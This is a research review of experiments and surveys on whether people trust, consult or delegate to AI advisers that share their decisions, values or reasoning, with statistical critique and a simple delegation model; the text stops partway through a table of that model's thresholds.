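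After each AI, participants would decide whether to delegate to it and rate how similar it seemed, because the two measures can diverge. *How does value similarity affect human reliance* found that when an AI disagreed with people, they changed their decisions more often if it was similar to them than if it was dissimilar, but not because they perceived it as similar.

How strongly a person favors one priority over another may also affect the result. In an exploratory analysis, Park and colleagues divided participants into thirds by how much more they valued one side of each dilemma than the other. Those with the smallest differences refused to let any adviser draft a message in 16% of choices, while those with the largest differences refused in 41%. But the refusals covered even the adviser that shared both their decisions and their reasons, so participants with the largest differences may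 have just wanted less help.

The experiment would have to be larger than the trials with medics. If each level of disagreement were tested on a separate group, each group would need about 290 people for an 80% chance of detecting a fall in delegation from 80% to 70%. Showing every participant all the levels would reduce that number. It is also necessary for finding individual limits, which an average can hide. If one medic stops delegating at 5% disagreement, another at 10% and a third at 20%, the average declines gradually, although each has a sharp limit.

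## Does the AI have to share the user's decision, the user's reasons, or both?

An AI whose priorities differ from its user's will usually make some different decisions and give different reasons for them. Most experiments on shared values have changed decisions and reasons together, so we can't tell from them whether people respond to the decisions or to the reasons.

### Experiments that varied values as a whole

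In the hostage experiment by Mehrotra and colleagues, each AI agent expressed its values through its advice. The agent that promoted security and self-direction told participants to follow protocol and hand the kidnapper to the police, but let them choose what equipment to carry. A participant who trusted this agent may have shared its values, or may only have agreed that the kidnapper should be handed to the police.

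When participants chose one agent to take into the building, more than 72% picked the one they had ranked highest for similarity and trust. One participant explained that the agent "thinks the same way as me" and would therefore back their decisions. This suggests that people may not separate similar thinking from similar decisions.

Narayanan, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *How does Value Similarity affect Human Reliance in AI-Assisted Ethical Decision Making?*, gave people recommendations on kidney allocation from an AI with similar or dissimilar ethical values. Each disagreement had more effect when it came from the similar AI, but the dissimilar AI had more effect on decisions overall, probably because it disagreed more often. However, the AI showed its values through its recommendations, so an AI that shared a person's values also tended to share their decisions.

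The robot in Bhat and colleagues' search task gave recommendations without reasons. *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bhat and Shi, 2023) describes that experiment, which had 24 students, and another in which 30 students worked with a robot that started with a good estimate of what students like them wanted. Average trust in the second experiment was between 0.71 and 0.73 whether or not the robot adjusted its weights to each student, probably because there was little left to adjust. The students were less willing to rely on the robot that adjusted than on one that never learned their weights (3.70 against 4.34 on a seven-point scale). Bhat and Shi suspect that the adjustments made the robot harder to predict.

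Even identical weights didn't guarantee trust. When Bhat and colleagues simulated a person and a robot who were both extremely cautious, trust was generally very low. The simulated person judged the robot by how each recommendation turned out, and constant precautions mostly waste time where threats are rare.

An AI's designers can also tell users what its values are. Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues (2026), in *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks*, found that people relied on a writing assistant about 20% less on average when they had seen a description of its values. Reliance fell most when the description didn't compare the AI's values with the person's own. The study compared seeing an AI's values with not seeing them, so it can't settle whether shared reasons help, but it suggests that stating an AI's values may put people on their guard.

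### Three advisers for each person

Park and colleagues designed their study to separate decisions from reasons. Their 121 participants, who lived in the US or the UK, first read 21 short descriptions of people and rated how much each person was like them. The researchers used these ratings to score each participant on ten basic values. Participants then read eight everyday dilemmas, each involving a conflict between two of these values. The researchers assumed that a participant would favour the option that served the value they scored higher on.

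In one dilemma, a person must choose between going to their best friend Maya's thirtieth birthday party and staying home to prepare an important presentation. The two values are benevolence, meaning care for people close to you, and achievement. A participant with a higher score for benevolence saw these three replies, here in shortened form:

| What the adviser shares | Recommendation | Reason |
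|---|---|---|
| Decision and reasons | Go to the party | Maya is anxious about it and has always supported you |
| Decision only | Go to the party | Handling both commitments shows discipline and builds your reputation |
| Reasons only | Stay home | You can't be a warm friend when you are exhausted |

Each adviser kept the same relation to the participant's values in all eight dilemmas. After reading the replies to each dilemma, participants had to choose which of the three advisers they would want to ask if they faced a similar decision themselves.

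These dilemmas are not typical of everyday life. Park and colleagues started with 200 and needed cases in which each value clearly favours a different option. One language model classified only 57 of the 200 as having strongly opposed values, and another classified only 49. Most of the rest involved more similar values, such as care for one person and the stability of a family, so two replies recommending the same option would have been hard to tell apart.

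### Which adviser people wanted to ask

The reasons-only adviser received 40% of the choices, the full match 31% and the decision-only adviser 29%. The reasons-only adviser led the full match by 8.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 13.7), so the lead is unlikely to be due to chance.

Park and colleagues suggest that people may seek advice partly to consider alternatives, and may like those based on values they hold. This is plausible. Someone who already wants to go to the party learns little from an adviser who agrees, but may not have thought that turning up exhausted is a poor way to care for Maya. Narayanan and colleagues' experiment offers some support, since people gave more weight to disagreement when it came from an AI with similar values. However, Park and colleagues didn't measure whether anyone reconsidered a decision, and they acknowledge that they can't tell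 whether participants were looking for alternatives.

A simpler explanation is that two advisers recommended one option and only one adviser recommended the other. Suppose participants ignore the reasons and pick an adviser who recommends what they would do themselves. If their value scores predict this correctly 60% of the time, the reasons-only adviser gets the other 40% of the choices, because no other adviser recommends that option. The full-match and decision-only advisers split the remaining 60% and get 30% each, which is almost exactly what happened.

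The calculation doesn't prove that participants chose this way. But the result fits people who care only about the decision just as well as it fits people who want an adviser to challenge them.

This explanation holds only if value scores predict decisions fairly poorly, which may well be the case. Park and colleagues never asked participants what they would do in the dilemmas, and they note that the same value can lead people to different actions. A kind person might still stay home to prepare the presentation. For that person, the "reasons-only" adviser matches both values and decision, while the "full match" adviser recommends something they wouldn't do. Before the main study, a separate group of annotators said what they would do and completed the values questionnaire, but Park and colleagues don't report how well the annotators' scores predicted their choices.

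The uneven number of recommendations doesn't affect the comparison between the full-match and decision-only advisers, because both recommended the same option. Adding shared reasons to a shared decision gained only 1.9 points, with an interval from −3.7 to 7.2, so shared reasons probably helped little here, if at all.

Participants may also have overlooked the difference in reasons, in which case the reasons couldn't have affected their preferences much. The annotators could usually identify the value behind a single reply. But when they compared two replies that recommended the same option, they rated the difference between the reasons at only 3.02 on average, on a scale from 1 (the same reason) to 5 (clearly different reasons).

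A fourth adviser, sharing neither the decision nor the reasons, would have made the results easier to interpret. The researchers had already written its replies. In Maya's case, it would recommend staying home because the presentation is a major test of competence. Each option would then have had two advisers, one arguing from each value. If the reasons-only adviser still beat the full match, the two-to-one split among advisers could no longer explain it. The researchers could also have asked participants for their own decision before showing any advice, and defined a match by that decision instead of by value scores.

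### Advice that people may have wanted to hear

The reasons-only adviser may also have appealed to participants by making tempting options seem morally acceptable. In questionnaires, 88% of participants put concern for others above personal success and power. In the four dilemmas about these values, the adviser therefore usually recommended the more self-interested option and gave an unselfish reason for it. It told these participants to take a better-paid job at a company with questionable ethics because they could press for better conduct from inside. It also told them to charge a friend for playing the piano at her charity event because honesty would protect the friendship.

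Someone who wants the job but thinks of themselves as principled might welcome this advice. In exploratory analyses, Park and colleagues found a stronger preference for the reasons-only adviser in these four dilemmas than in the four about independence and security or social expectations. A general wish for alternative views would not by itself explain this difference. People may also have understated their ambition, in which case they often favoured the self-interested option all along.

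Participants' explanations of their overall favourite don't clearly show that they wanted alternatives either. Language models coded 95 of these explanations. The most common reason, given in 31, was that the adviser matched the participant's own views. These 31 were split about evenly among the full-match adviser (nine), the decision-only adviser (12) and the reasons-only adviser (10). Another 18 people praised their favourite for considering several sides fairly, of whom 11 preferred the decision-only adviser and only five the reasons-only adviser. These numbers are small, but if people liked the reasons-only adviser because it broadened their view, we would expect more of its supporters to mention this.

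### Choosing an adviser for new tasks

In the next part of the study, participants considered using the same advisers for new tasks. Six of these were answering someone close after a disagreement, replying to a hostile public comment, apologising to a friend, dividing $1,000 among charities, choosing which job candidates to advance, and removing posts from a forum. For each, participants said which adviser they would consult and which they would let act for them. They also read about five friends who wanted advice, and chose whether to write a reply themselves or let an adviser draft it. This time they could turn down all three advisers.

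| Use of the adviser | Refused all three | Full match's lead over reasons-only (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Advice on the dilemmas | Not possible | −8.3 points (−13.7 to −2.7) |
| Consulting on new tasks | 12% | +6.7 points (−2.8 to 16.1) |
| Drafting a message | 27% | +8.9 points (−2.3 to 20.1) |
| Acting for the user | 38% | +1.6 points (−9.6 to 12.9) |

Among the 114 participants who chose an adviser at least once in the new tasks, preference shifted 12.9 points from the reasons-only adviser towards the full match (interval 5.0 to 20.6). Excluding refusals, the reasons-only adviser had led by about 7 points among these people, and in the new tasks the full match led by 6. The evidence supports the shift well, but the new lead is uncertain because its interval runs from −2.6 to 14.6. Participants may have ended up with no preference between the two.

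Park and colleagues suggest that people pay more attention to an adviser's decisions when they consider handing it a task. If that were the cause, the full match's lead should grow as the AI gains control. But the lead already appeared for consulting, where the user keeps as much control as when asking for advice on a dilemma, and it was smallest for acting. The intervals are wide enough that a real increase is possible, but these figures provide no evidence of one. Park and colleagues say they can't attribute the change to control alone, because the tasks and the available information changed too.

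The uneven number of recommendations could also explain the change. In the dilemmas, participants could see what each adviser recommended, and anyone who wanted the less expected option had only one adviser to choose. In the new tasks, they saw no recommendations, so the reasons-only adviser lost this advantage. Participants also saw a reminder of what each adviser had decided in the earlier dilemmas, which may have drawn their attention to decisions and away from reasons.

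### When people refuse to let any adviser act

Participants who let an adviser act for them chose the full match, the decision-only adviser and the reasons-only adviser about a third of the time each, with no detectable difference between them. But only 93 people contributed to this comparison, and the intervals are consistent with any adviser leading another by about ten points, which would matter to a company deciding how to build an assistant.

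Participants also had little basis for choosing. They had to predict how an adviser would screen job candidates or moderate a forum from what it had said about a birthday party and a boss who insists on paying for dinner, and they never saw how any adviser would handle the new tasks. Even someone who cared a great deal about a match could have chosen almost at random. In the triage trials, medics had seen each AI decide cases like those it would face, and they usually chose the aligned one.

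The study's clearest result is that, for the same six tasks, participants refused all three advisers 26 percentage points more often for acting than for consulting (interval 19.8 to 32.2). Of the 121 participants, 28 wouldn't let any adviser act on any task, while only seven wouldn't consult one on any task. The two questions appeared on the same screen, one above the other, which may have encouraged participants to answer them differently, but this is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

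The refusals for drafting are harder to interpret, because people who refused a draft had to write the message themselves, and some may have refused because they enjoy writing to a friend rather than because they objected to the AI.

People refused to let an adviser act about as often for personal messages (37%) as for tasks that affect other people, such as screening candidates (40%). This is a little surprising, since a bad screening decision can keep a stranger from getting a job, which is more serious than the embarrassment of sending a bad apology. But the tasks were hypothetical, so nobody had to answer to a friend or a rejected candidate. In real use, people might be more careful about decisions that affect others, or might delegate more of them to save time.

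Each of these choices included a full match, so a match on both decisions and reasons, at least as the researchers defined it, was often not enough. Some participants may not have recognised the match, and others may have doubted that it would last. In four studies of 2,604 people, *People are wary of AI giving moral advice* found that even those who agreed with an AI adviser's decision expected to disagree with it more in future than with a human adviser. For someone with that expectation, eight good answers from an AI are weaker evidence about the ninth than eight from a person.

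Others may object to letting an AI send their apology, whatever it says. Researchers could test this by showing people the exact message and the AI's reasons for it, and asking whether the AI may send it. If many people approved of both but still refused, a closer match would do little to change their minds.

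## Does familiar reasoning make an AI's explanations easier to understand and trust?

The advisers in Park and colleagues' study gave reasons that anyone could follow, such as a friend's anxiety about her birthday party. The reasons for a medical decision can be much harder to follow, particularly if the AI relies on things no doctor would consider. Keswani and colleagues suggest in their position paper that people will understand an AI's explanations more easily if the AI reasons in a way they already know.

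According to research into how people understand one another, people by default interpret someone else's thinking by comparing it with their own. Evaluating reasoning unlike theirs takes effort because they have to set their own point of view aside. For example, a medic who treats the worst injured first can quickly check an AI's claim that casualty A is losing blood faster than casualty B. If the AI instead reports that A resembles forty earlier patients who did well after early treatment, she has to work out why the resemblance matters.

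Keswani and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has directly tested whether familiar reasoning makes AI explanations easier to understand, but other researchers have tested parts of the idea.

### Predicting an AI by comparison with oneself

Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022), in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, propose that people expect an AI to decide as they would until an explanation suggests otherwise. People then interpret the explanation by comparing it with the one they would have given.

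To test this, they showed participants 89 images and asked which of two labels an image-recognition AI had given each one. The AI had mislabelled 59 of them. One group of 41 people saw only the images. Another 46 also saw saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most influenced the AI. Other participants drew around the parts they considered important for each label.

Without the maps, participants expected the AI to choose the correct label 73% of the time, although it did so for only a third of the images. Because a person could easily label the images, Yang and colleagues take this as evidence that people project their own judgment onto the AI. But participants may have believed that such systems are accurate. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because the label participants would have chosen themselves was usually the correct one.

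The maps improved participants' predictions by about 14 percentage points on images the AI had got wrong, and made them slightly worse on those it had got right. Yang and colleagues model the change with Bayes' rule:

$$P(c \mid \text{map}) = \frac{P(c)\,e^{\lambda s_c}}{\sum_k P(k)\,e^{\lambda s_k}}$$

Here $P(c)$ is how likely a person thinks label $c$ is before seeing the map, $s_c$ is the similarity (from 0 to 1) between the map and the region people drew for that label, and $\lambda$ sets how much the similarity matters.

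Suppose someone is 70% sure that the AI labelled an image "toaster" and gives "quill" the other 30%. The map has a similarity of 0.3 to the region people drew for the toaster and 0.8 to the region they drew for the quill. If $\lambda$ is 3, the probability of "quill" rises to about 66%. Across the images, the model's predictions correlated closely with participants' answers (Spearman's ρ = .86). The model starts from the control group's guesses, which explain some of this correlation, but it predicted the answers significantly better than those guesses alone.

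If the map had been equally similar to both regions, the person would have learned nothing and stayed at 30% for "quill". So an explanation can tell a person a lot even if it is quite unlike the one she would give for her own answer, as long as it resembles one she would give for some other answer. If this carries over to triage, a medic could easily understand an AI that favours its own unit, even if she would never do so herself. She would have more trouble understanding an AI whose reasons didn't resemble any she could imagine a medic giving.

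The experiment measured how well people predicted the AI. It didn't measure how much effort this took or whether they trusted the AI.

### Dermatologists and an AI that names the same features

The best-known evidence on trust comes from Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*. They trained an AI on 3,611 images of skin lesions in which dermatologists had marked features of melanoma, such as grey patterns, or of ordinary moles (nevi). The AI looks for these features and diagnoses melanoma if it finds at least two melanoma features.

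In the study, 116 clinicians, nearly all of them dermatologists, diagnosed sets of 15 images in three rounds at least two weeks apart. In the first round, they had no help and picked features from a list to explain each diagnosis. In the second, they saw the AI's diagnosis, and in the third, they also saw which features the AI had found and where. In the last two rounds, they rated their trust in the AI's decision from 1 to 10.

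The researchers measured overlap as twice the number of shared features divided by the total length of both lists. If a dermatologist lists three features, the AI lists two, and one feature is on both lists, the overlap is 2/5, or 0.4. The average overlap was 0.27 between a clinician and the AI and 0.28 between two clinicians looking at the same image, so the AI's features matched a clinician's about as closely as another clinician's did.

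To separate shared reasons from shared decisions, Chanda and colleagues looked only at cases where the clinician and the AI had reached the same diagnosis:

| Shared diagnosis | Correlation between overlap and trust |
|---|---|
| Either | 0.09 |
| Melanoma | 0.23 |
| Nevus | −0.10 |

Trust increased with overlap, but very weakly. Overlap accounted for less than 1% of the variation in trust ranks across all cases and about 5% for melanoma. Agreement with the AI's diagnosis made much more difference. Clinicians' trust ratings averaged 7.55 when they agreed with the diagnosis and 4.8 when they didn't.

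For nevi, the AI's most common explanation was "melanoma simulator", meaning a mole that looks like a melanoma. It had learned this largely from one dermatologist, who used the label for most of the nevi, and many participants didn't think it applied. Chanda and colleagues suspect that this explains the missing correlation. They cite research by Grgić-Hlača and others in which people judged a machine more useful and predictable when it made human-like errors. Their guess is reasonable, but they made it after seeing the result.

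Easy cases could also produce a correlation between overlap and trust, because when a melanoma is obvious, everyone names the same features and trusts the diagnosis. But then overlap should also predict trust in the second round, when clinicians saw no explanations, and the correlation there was −0.05. This is a good check, although the paper reports it only for both diagnoses combined, not for melanoma alone, where the correlation was strongest.

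The average ratings reported in the paper imply that explanations raised clinicians' trust from about 6.7 to 6.95 out of 10, or roughly 3%. The paper's headline figure of 17.5% is probably an average of percentage changes for individual cases, which would count a rise from 2 to 4 as 100% but a fall from 4 to 2 as only −50%. Every clinician also saw the explanations last, so some of the increase may come from getting used to the AI. And since nobody saw explanations in an unfamiliar style, we can't tell whether clinicians liked the resemblance to their own reasoning or just liked having an explanation.

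### Does unfamiliar reasoning take more effort?

In the team's next study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025) measured effort more directly by tracking dermatologists' eyes. Each dermatologist diagnosed 16 images, first with the AI's diagnosis alone and then with explanations as well. The researchers counted fixations, the moments when the eyes rest on one point, because more fixations suggest more mental effort.

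| | Agreed with the AI | Disagreed with the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis alone | 14.2 | 19.6 |
| Diagnosis and explanation | 16.7 | 22.7 |

Dermatologists looked at more points when they disagreed with the AI. The effort of understanding unfamiliar reasoning can't be the main cause, because the difference was nearly as large when they saw no reasoning at all. Perhaps they checked the image again after an unexpected diagnosis, or disagreed more often on lesions that were hard to judge. A better test would be whether they also looked at more points when they agreed with the AI's diagnosis for different reasons, but the team doesn't report this.

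Accuracy rose from 79.9% to 82.7% with explanations in this study. In the 2024 study, accuracy rose from 66% to 72% when clinicians saw the AI's diagnosis, but the further rise to 73% when explanations were added was not significant. The team suggests several reasons for the difference, including that the newer study's AI was more accurate and its explanations were shorter, giving only the feature the AI was most confident about. If brevity helped, an explanation in familiar terms can still be hard to use when it is too long. Practice may also have helped, since the dermatologists had already seen the same images in the first phase.

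The evidence is inconsistent on whether explanations in familiar terms help most the clinicians who know those terms best, as they should if familiarity saves effort. In the 2024 study, the gain in accuracy from explanations was slightly larger for clinicians with more experience of examining lesions this way (correlation 0.20). In the 2025 study, it was unrelated to years of experience in dermatology. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* mentions a 2023 study by Gaube and colleagues in which the less experienced clinicians gained most. Experts may have less to learn from the explanations, even if they understand the terms better.

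### What experts want from an explanation

Clinicians often say they want explanations that fit how they already work. Corti, Oltmans and colleagues (2024), in *It Is a Moving Process*, studied the needs of clinicians in lung medicine. According to Keswani and colleagues, physicians wanted to see the critical steps towards a decision in the language of their practice, with familiar evidence such as test results and medical literature. They particularly liked explanations that mirrored their own thinking. Keswani and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Bobek and others, in which experts struggled to interpret explanations that didn't fit how their discipline reasons. Bobek's finding is more relevant to understanding, because people can like an explanation without understanding it.

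Experts may also care less about how the AI works than its developers expect. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) describes an AI that estimates a patient's risk of cerebral palsy from video. The developers assumed that clinicians would want technical explanations of how it worked, but the clinicians wanted to compare its prediction with their own judgment. When clinicians disagreed, the one who had seen signs of the condition would show the others that moment in the video. The developers therefore had the AI mark the parts of the video that suggested a higher risk, so that clinicians could rewatch them and decide whether they agreed.

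This fits Yang and colleagues' theory, since the clinicians were comparing the AI's evidence with their own. They needed evidence they could inspect and judge for themselves, but the AI didn't have to reach its prediction the way they would.

Clinicians may welcome unfamiliar reasoning if it is medically plausible. One doctor in *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026) usually focused on albumin and potassium, while the AI emphasised sodium and the hormone PTH. She said this "opened up my thinking" and would make her consult the literature. But when the AI's logic was clinically implausible, the explanations made its errors obvious, and clinicians quickly lost trust.

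Experts' stated preferences may also differ from what influences them. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) summarises a 2024 study by Prinster and colleagues, in which radiologists were more accurate and more receptive to an AI's advice when the AI pointed to features of the image in front of them than when it compared the image with typical examples. The radiologists were largely unaware of this influence, so interviews might not have revealed it.

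### Do explanations help more when people agree with the AI?

An explanation seems most useful when the AI does something unexpected. A medic who would have treated casualty A may not care why the AI chose A, but she will want a reason if it chooses B. Keswani and colleagues cite Riveiro and Thill (2022) to support the view that explanations are particularly important for trust when the AI's choice differs from the user's. In their pilot study for DARPA's programme, Smith and colleagues claim instead that explanations have the greatest effect on people who already agree with the AI.

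The 263 participants were civilians with no medical training. Each responded to four triage scenarios and, for each, saw an artificial decision-maker handle a similar case with different injuries. It made either the same kind of choice as the participant or the opposite one. One group could press a button to read an explanation, another saw it automatically, and a third got none. Participants then rated their trust on a five-point scale.

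Agreement multiplied the odds of a higher trust rating by 1.87 (p = .02). If 40% of people gave a high rating to a decision-maker who disagreed with them, about 55% would give one to a decision-maker who agreed. The 1.87 estimate applies only to the group with the button, because the statistical model allows the effect of agreement to differ between groups. It may also be somewhat inflated, because the survey included statements about whether the decision-maker's approach matched the participant's, as well as about trustworthiness.

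We can use the model's estimates to compare the odds of a higher rating in all six situations, setting the odds for disagreement in the button group to 1:

| Explanation | Disagreed | Agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Behind a button | 1.00 | 1.87 |
| Shown automatically | 0.94 | 1.86 |
| None | 0.64 | 1.68 |

Trust was highest where people agreed with the decision-maker and could read an explanation, but agreement alone already produced high trust. Comparing the rows within each column shows the effect of an explanation. Showing one automatically, instead of giving none, multiplied the odds by about 1.5 when people disagreed (0.64 to 0.94) and by only 1.1 when they agreed (1.68 to 1.86). These estimates point in the opposite direction to Smith and colleagues' claim.

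But they don't establish the opposite either. Two interaction terms in the model test whether the effect of agreement depends on the kind of explanation, and neither is significant (p = .89 for automatic explanations versus the button, and p = .36 for no explanation versus the button). The second estimate is also very imprecise, since the effect of agreement without an explanation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.7 to 2.9 times as large as with the button. Even the lower trust among people who disagreed and got no explanation could be due to chance (p = .10).

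The study is therefore evidence that shared decisions affect trust, but it doesn't establish whether explanations add to that effect. It also didn't vary how closely the explanations matched participants' own reasoning, so it doesn't show whether familiar reasons work better than unfamiliar ones.

### Understanding without trust, and trust without understanding

Explanations can also make people more confident in an AI without changing what they do. Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023), in *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, showed 24 intensive-care clinicians an AI's treatment recommendations for patients with sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. For each of 750 patient states, the AI had learned which of 25 combinations of fluids and blood-pressure drugs seemed to reduce deaths most. Critics had complained that its recommendations often differed from clinicians' best understanding.

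Explanations made the clinicians more confident in the AI but didn't seem to make them follow its recommendations more often. Many accepted one part of a recommendation and changed or delayed another, which the researchers call negotiation. For instance, a clinician might give the recommended fluids but hold back the drug. A single trust rating would not show which parts of the AI's reasoning these clinicians accept.

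Greater confidence also doesn't mean that people can tell when the AI is right. According to *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026), almost all types of explanation have changed how much weight clinicians give to an AI's advice, without necessarily helping them tell good advice from bad. The paper also describes skin-diagnosis experiments by Xu and colleagues, in which explanations made lay people more likely to accept an AI's advice uncritically, while experienced physicians were better at resisting incorrect advice.

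There is reasonable evidence that people interpret an AI's explanation by comparing it with their own, and that experts find familiar terms and evidence easier to use. This doesn't mean the AI has to weigh the evidence as they do. Yang and colleagues' participants gained most from explanations when the AI had made a mistake, so the most informative part of an explanation can be where it differs from the user's reasoning.

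The evidence that familiar reasoning increases trust is weaker than the evidence that it helps understanding. The dermatologists' trust was slightly higher when their reasons overlapped with the AI's for melanoma, but was no higher for nevi. Agreement on the diagnosis mattered much more. Clinicians have also gained confidence in systems that reason quite differently from them, and lost trust in one system when they understood its reasoning well enough to see that it was wrong.

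A direct test could use two AIs that make the same decisions in different ways. One would consider the same factors as a medic but weight them somewhat differently, and the other would rely on patterns in past cases that are unfamiliar to her. Both would explain their decisions truthfully. The medic would predict their decisions in new cases and, separately, rate her trust in each AI and say whether she would delegate to it. Some of the AIs' decisions would have to differ from hers, because otherwise she could predict both AIs just by asking what she would do.

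## How much does a match count beside accuracy, stakes and control?

A medic who wants an AI to reason as she does may still choose one that reasons differently if it makes fewer mistakes or if she can easily overrule it. To learn how much the match itself matters, researchers have to hold accuracy and control equal or vary them separately from the match.

### A survey with accuracy held equal

For their ICML position paper, Keswani and colleagues surveyed 150 people in the US through Prolific, a website where researchers recruit participants. They excluded eight who finished unusually quickly or slowly. Participants read about three imaginary kinds of AI:

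- Process-hidden AI gives no accurate account of how it reached its output.
- Machine-reasoning AI explains itself accurately, but its reasoning can feel "unfamiliar or foreign" and is very different from the participant's own.
- Human-reasoning AI also explains itself accurately, and its reasoning mirrors how "a thoughtful, informed person" would approach the problem.

When asked to assume that all three were equally accurate, 86.6% of participants could imagine preferring human-reasoning AI in some situation. For each of 16 tasks, they then chose one of the three or stated no preference. A statistically significant majority chose human-reasoning AI for five tasks, including advice on moral dilemmas, medical allocation, bail decisions and military targeting. Participants leaned towards machine reasoning for troubleshooting software, analysing investment risk and flagging card fraud. They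 were least likely to have a preference about weather forecasts and scheduling meetings.

Five tasks out of 16 may understate how often most people would prefer human reasoning. Keswani and colleagues corrected for testing 16 tasks at once, so a preference counted as a clear majority only if roughly 62% of these participants shared it. A 58% majority would have counted as undecided.

On the other hand, the descriptions favoured human-reasoning AI. Most people would like to rely on someone thoughtful and informed, and "foreign" makes the alternative sound unpleasant. The description also didn't mention the participant's own reasoning. A thoughtful, informed person might rank a medic's priorities quite differently from the participant, so the 16 answers are evidence that people want good human reasoning, but not that they want reasoning like their own.

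Participants' comments raise another doubt. Many said they would choose human-reasoning AI to learn how it had reached its answer, but machine-reasoning AI would have told them that too. Some wanted reasons they could pass on to others. One participant, who presents results to corporate stakeholders, had found that the stakeholders distrust unfamiliar reasoning. An AI for this participant would have to match the stakeholders' reasoning at least as much as the participant's own.

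The next questions did concern the participant's own reasoning. Participants imagined buying an autonomous car that might have to choose whom to protect in an unavoidable crash, and running a hospital where an AI allocates kidneys when staff are short. Most considered accuracy essential. Over a quarter also considered it essential that the AI decide as they would with enough time and information. About another quarter called this very desirable, and nearly half cared less about it, even though lives were at stake.

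Participants also ranked six systems for each of these two cases. They ranked a human-reasoning AI that they could understand and modify first, one that they could understand but not modify second, and a machine-reasoning AI that they could understand and modify third. The third system was described as reasoning in a fundamentally different way from the participant, whatever they modified. Its lower rank may therefore be evidence that a match matters more than control, but only more than control that can't produce a match.

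For the rankings, Keswani and colleagues defined accuracy as how well the AI's decisions matched those the participant would make with enough time and information. All six systems therefore matched the participant's decisions equally well. If participants understood that definition, those who ranked human reasoning first wanted more than an AI that makes the same decisions they would.

### Do people want a closer match when more is at stake?

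Keswani and colleagues also asked how much five qualities would increase participants' trust in an AI, first for low-stakes decisions and then for high-stakes ones. Participants chose their own examples, which were mostly films and restaurants for low stakes and medicine for high stakes. Every quality mattered more at high stakes, on a scale from 0 to 5:

| Quality | Increase at high stakes | 95% interval |
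|---|---|---|
| Explains its decisions clearly | 0.80 | 0.57 to 1.05 |
| Corrects errors and biases the user is prone to | 0.76 | 0.51 to 0.99 |
| Is accurate and reliable | 0.65 | 0.44 to 0.85 |
| Lets the user adjust how it decides | 0.55 | 0.33 to 0.79 |
| Decides in a similar way to the user | 0.37 | 0.11 to 0.62 |

Higher stakes increased the importance of a match, but less than that of any other quality. The intervals overlap, so the order is uncertain. People also seem to want an AI to correct their biases more when the decision is serious (second row), even though it must then depart from how they actually decide. This fits the idea that they want an AI to follow the reasoning they endorse rather than their habits.

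### Should trust depend on performance alone?

Korteling and colleagues argued in 2021 that trust in AI "should be primarily based on its objective performance" (quoted in Keswani and colleagues). On this view, if an AI makes good decisions, it doesn't matter whether a person would have reached them the same way. A patient can sensibly prefer a surgeon with excellent results to one whose thinking she finds familiar.

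Keswani and colleagues agree that accuracy is among the most important criteria and that many systems need no cognitive alignment. But they argue that some people will refuse to use an AI that reasons unlike them, whatever its results, and that developers should be able to build these people one that reasons as they do. They also argue that matching a user's reasoning need not reduce accuracy, since early attempts, including the two-stage models by Cousins and colleagues, have not always done so.

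The first reply is about what people will accept, so it doesn't refute a claim about what they ought to base their trust on. A stronger reply is that performance is only partly measurable where there are no known correct answers to check against. Researchers can check whether an AI correctly predicted a kidney patient's survival, but not whether it was right to prioritize survival over time on the waiting list.

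Surveys suggest that the public wants to understand AI decisions but puts accuracy ahead of explanations when it has to choose. Nussberger, Luo and colleagues (2022) found this in seven studies with 2,475 people, reported in *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence*. Participants most wanted to understand decisions when stakes were high or resources were scarce.

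Two UK citizens' juries of 18 people each spent five days comparing AI systems that differed in accuracy and explainability. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* reports that the juries favoured accuracy in two healthcare scenarios. In two scenarios outside healthcare, they valued explainability at least as much as accuracy, partly because an explanation can help people learn and improve their prospects.

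Neither project varied how closely the AI's reasoning matched the participant's. But a person can hardly recognise a match without some explanation, so people who would give up explanations for accuracy would presumably give up some of the match too. We can't estimate how much from the survey by Keswani and colleagues, because accuracy never differed in it.

### The economics of delegation

Economists have studied a similar trade-off when managers delegate to employees, who often know more about a decision but may want something different. Anesi and Seidmann (2009), in *Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States*, trace this research back to Holmström in 1984. Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, compared handing the decision to a better-informed employee with asking the employee for advice. In his model, the manager does better to delegate as long as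 the employee's aims don't differ too much from the manager's, relative to how uncertain the manager is.

A simpler version, which compares delegating with deciding alone, shows how a match and accuracy trade off. Suppose a medic must decide what share of the remaining blood, from 0 to 1, to give one casualty. She can only estimate which share is best by her own standards, and her typical error is $s$. The AI's typical error is $e$, and because its priorities differ from hers, it also aims for a share that is $b$ away from the best one by her standards.

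Suppose the harm grows with the square of the distance from the best share. If the AI's error in a particular case is $\varepsilon$, it misses the best share by $b + \varepsilon$, and the average harm is

$$E[(b+\varepsilon)^2] = b^2 + 2b\,E[\varepsilon] + E[\varepsilon^2] = b^2 + e^2$$

The middle term disappears because the AI's errors average zero. If the medic decides herself, the average harm is $s^2$. She should therefore delegate when

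$$b^2 + e^2 < s^2$$

which means that she can tolerate any $b$ below $\sqrt{s^2 - e^2}$. Suppose her typical error is 0.3. If the AI's is 0.2, she can tolerate a difference in aims of up to about 0.22. If the AI's is 0.29, it barely improves on her, and she can tolerate a difference of only 0.08. The next table compares her with a novice and an expert.

| User's own error | Tolerable $b$ if AI's error is 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
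|---|---|---|---|
| Novice, 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.41 |
| Medic, 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.08 |
| Expert, 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.06 | None |

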